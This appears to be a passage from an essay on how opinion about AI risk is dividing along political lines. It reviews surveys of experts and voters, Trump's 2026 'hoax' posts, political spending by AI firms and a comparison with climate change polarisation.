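Field's evidence is weaker than it looks. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in opinion. Knowing a theory's terms also doesn't show that the theory is right, since believers in astrology know more of its terms than astronomers do. In Field's defence, instrumental convergence is an argument as well as a term, and people who have never encountered it can't have rejected it.

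The sample is a bigger problem. Field's percentages imply that only about eight respondents were safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship that supported the survey. They know the terms from their work and are worried, so a handful of people could account for much of the link between knowledge and concern.

Field also gave each participant one of four texts to read, chosen at random, including a summary of the danger by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and a magazine article that didn't mention it. Opinions barely changed. If ignorance were the main obstacle, we would expect Russell's text to make some difference, but only 87 people reached this stage, so the test could have detected only a large effect.

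Profession predicts opinion far better than vocabulary does in this survey. This doesn't prove group loyalty, because people who fear AI are more likely to become safety researchers. An experimenter could learn more by showing experts the same result, attributed to either a friendly laboratory or a rival.

The camps also agree more than their names for each other suggest. About 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% said that people overstate those risks, so at least a fifth must have said both. People in industry were the least likely to call safety work a waste of time, which would be surprising if they were simply defending their salaries.

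### What voters wanted before September 2026

Until recently, AI barely divided political parties. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* reports a survey of 14,239 people in seven countries, conducted in December 2025. Their average agreement that AI requires regulation was 5.28 on a scale from 1 to 7. People on the left scored 0.09 points higher than people in the centre, and people on the right scored 0.04 points lower, but neither difference was statistically significant. People who saw AI as more of a risk than an opportunity scored 0.63 points higher than those who saw it as more of an opportunity.

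Those figures are adjusted for other characteristics, including how risky people think AI is. If ideology affects support for regulation by making AI seem more or less dangerous, this adjustment hides the effect. But the researchers also ran an experiment without that problem, in which each person saw nine pairs of imaginary rules and chose one from each pair. A rule to protect people's safety was about 12 percentage points more likely to be chosen than one to promote innovation, and people on the left and right hardly differed in their choices.

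This study measured ideology with three questions about income equality, public ownership and the government's responsibilities. Someone's views on public ownership may have little to do with whether they believe Donald Trump about AI, so the result doesn't rule out a division by party.

American evidence from the same period shows majorities for regulation in both parties, with a modest gap between them. In April 2025, 66% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans wanted strict regulation, according to *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*, by Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues. They found no significant effect of party after allowing for other characteristics, but one of those was ideology, which overlaps so heavily with party in the United States that there may have been little effect left to find. Politicians were even more united. That summer, after 17 Republican governors objected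 to a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from Trump's tax bill.

Toscano and Stone (2026), in *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism*, asked almost 6,200 Americans how a candidate's position on AI would affect their vote, randomly varying the candidate's party and position. Both Trump voters and Harris voters preferred candidates who would make AI companies liable for harm to children. Republican-leaning voters in Michigan and Louisiana strongly disliked candidates who would stop states from regulating AI. People are poor at predicting their own votes, and the institute that published the survey has campaigned against blocking state regulation of AI. Still, the result fits the dial tests, in which conservatives and liberals supported the same six policies.

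### Does politicising AI put people off?

Voters in both parties wanted rules for AI, so it's odd that politicians said so little about it for so long. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation based on an experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024.

They randomly assigned people to read either nothing or one of three statements by an imaginary politician. In the optimistic statement, the politician promised new jobs and support for AI. In the pessimistic one, the politician warned of job losses and promised to protect workers. The balanced one included some of each. Participants then said whether politicians should intervene, and whether they would sign one of three petitions on Change.org. Among people who read nothing, 64% wanted intervention and 45% were willing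 to sign. The table shows how the statements changed those shares, in percentage points.

| Statement | Wanted politicians to intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | No significant change |

A three-point fall means that about one in 15 of the people who would have been willing to sign no longer were. The statements also moved people away from the extremes, because optimists responded most to bad news and pessimists to good news. Under Kahan's theory, people who see a question as a test of loyalty should move towards the extremes, so most people evidently didn't see AI that way in late 2024. Battiston and colleagues conclude that parties looking for an issue to divide voters had little reason to choose AI.

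The paper's subtitle, "Politicizing AI Reduces Mobilization Potential", is too broad. The pessimistic statement, which most resembles what campaigners say, didn't significantly reduce willingness to sign a petition. All three statements were about jobs and the economy, not extinction. Only about 3% of participants went on to sign a petition, and the researchers couldn't tell which statement those people had read. When the researchers questioned some participants again about two months later, the effects on policy preferences had disappeared.

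The imaginary politician also had no party. Real voters usually know which side a politician is on, and that knowledge can turn their answer to a question of fact into a sign of group loyalty.

### The "hoax"

On 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei called for a slowdown, Trump made his view clear to Republicans. In one of six posts that day, he called himself the "Hoax Buster" and said he was breaking the hoax that AI would "take over, consume, and destroy the World", according to RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster': Trump rejects AI danger warnings* (2026). He called this hoax wilder than the investigation of his links with Russia or the "Global Warming Scam".

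In another post, quoted in Hindustan Times' *‘Will be bigger than internet’: Trump advocates for AI amid ‘doomsday’ warnings*, Trump said that the people warning about AI were "the same people" who had warned about climate change. He added both his impeachments to the list of hoaxes and blamed "Radical Left Dumocrats", as NDTV Profit's *Trump’s AI Message* reports. This placed AI risk among questions that Republicans already answered as a group. The grouping was odd because the loudest recent warnings had come from heads of AI companies. One of them, Elon Musk, had spent more than $250 million helping to elect Trump in 2024.

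House Speaker Mike Johnson offered a milder interpretation, telling reporters Trump meant that people are "not all going to be dead in 10 years", according to Truthout's *Describing Himself as a “Hoax Buster,” Trump Dismisses Legitimate AI Concerns*. Most people who worry about extinction could nearly agree with that, and even Hubinger thinks AI probably won't kill everyone within a decade. But they would object to the word "hoax", which implies that somebody made the danger up.

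Democrats and Republicans had started to diverge on AI before Trump's posts. Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) gives the percentage in each party who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. The latest survey was in June.

| Year | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 45 | 31 |
| 2022 | 45 | 31 |
| 2023 | 59 | 46 |
| 2024 | 55 | 46 |
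| 2025 | 50 | 51 |
| 2026 | 49 | 56 |

Since 2023, concern about AI has risen from 45% to 63% among liberal Democrats and fallen by 14 points among conservative Republicans, while hardly changing among moderates in both parties. One would expect this pattern if opinions about AI were becoming a sign of party loyalty. But a Democrat could also reasonably fear AI more under Trump than under Biden because she trusts Trump's government less to control it.

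Polls from the autumn show a gap between left and right, though its size varies. Between 13 and 15 September, Politico's pollsters asked 2,064 adults how likely AI was to destroy humanity. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), which groups people by their 2024 vote, 17% on each side said it almost certainly would. Including those who saw a significant or moderate risk, the totals were 72% on the left and 61% on the right. The gap was wider on whether to support a pause, which 58% of the left and 44% of the right favoured.

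In October, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of human extinction, The Pulse of NH reported. That gap is wider than in Politico's poll, but the questions were different, so it would be wrong to attribute the difference to Trump's posts. In the AP-NORC poll, three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast, according to Boston 25 News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. Republicans cared more about competing with China, while most people in both parties wanted the government to protect workers and keep AI under human control.

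Neither party has yet won voters' trust on AI. In an NBC News poll in March, 20% thought Republicans would handle AI better and 19% chose Democrats, and a Republican pollster called the issue "up for grabs" (Newsmax's *Poll* (2026)). In April, Fox News' *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* put Democrats ahead by 51% to 46%, which was within the margin of error. The October AP-NORC poll still found that few people thought either party had an advantage.

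### Money and alliances across the camps

AI companies and their investors have sought allies in both parties. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes most state regulation of AI, started in August 2025 with pledges of more than $100 million. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It set up separate arms for Democratic and Republican candidates. An early target was Alex Bores, a candidate in a Democratic primary who had sponsored New York's AI safety bill. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group, Public First Action, which backs supporters of safety rules in both parties. Such spending encourages fights over AI within each party as much as between them.

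Opponents of the companies also come from both parties. Toscano and Stone showed voters anonymous quotations about AI, and 44% agreed with one that called AI a threat to "the working man". The quotation came from Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, but many supporters of Bernie Sanders could have said the same. In October 2025 Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, who held senior posts under Obama and Biden, both signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it is safe.

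Professional camps can join forces too. On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", on the grounds that it warned against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. Within a week, more than 1,000 people had signed, from safety researchers to people who want AI developed faster. The physicist Max Tegmark, who has campaigned for years against the danger of extinction, and Steven Pinker both signed, agreeing about one company's conduct while still disagreeing about superintelligence. Safety researchers probably want Anthropic to slow down, while accelerationists may only want it to stop lecturing others, so such an alliance may not last beyond the statement.

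Distrust of the companies can also bring critics of present harms closer to people who fear catastrophe. After Trump's posts, Evan Greer, who directs the digital rights group Fight for the Future, said that nobody should trust "these self-interested billionaires" but people should believe them when they call their technology dangerous. Greer wanted strict rules that covered both existing and future harms.

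### The comparison with climate change

The American parties once seemed able to agree on climate change. During the 1988 election campaign George H. W. Bush, a Republican, promised to fight the greenhouse effect with "the White House effect". In the late 1990s Gallup found that roughly half of each party thought global warming had already begun. By 2008 about three-quarters of Democrats thought so, but only about four in ten Republicans. In between, governments had negotiated the Kyoto treaty, conservative think tanks and some energy companies had attacked the science, and Al Gore, a former Democratic vice-president, had become the best-known person warning about climate change.

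Early agreement between the parties therefore doesn't guarantee that they will keep agreeing. In 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the economy, yet the parties later divided over climate. The 99 to 1 vote on state AI laws may be just as poor a guide to whether they will agree on AI. Trump's claim that the same people are behind both the climate and AI warnings could speed up a split, because Republicans who distrust climate campaigners can extend that distrust to people who warn about AI without learning anything about AI.

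There are good reasons to expect AI to take a different course from climate change. Oil companies mostly played down the danger of their product, while several heads of AI companies have publicly warned about theirs. Climate scientists overwhelmingly agree that people are warming the planet, but AI experts are divided over the risk of extinction, so a Republican who thinks extinction unlikely isn't rejecting a scientific consensus. The gap between the parties is also still much smaller on AI. In 2022, 78% of Democrats and 23% of Republicans called climate change a major threat to the country, a gap of 55 points, compared with 16 points on the risk of extinction from AI.

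AI also raises concerns that a president can't easily talk voters out of. Republicans who laugh at the idea of killer robots may still worry about their own jobs or object to a nearby data centre. In Pew's June survey, 68% of Republicans and 75% of Democrats expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years.
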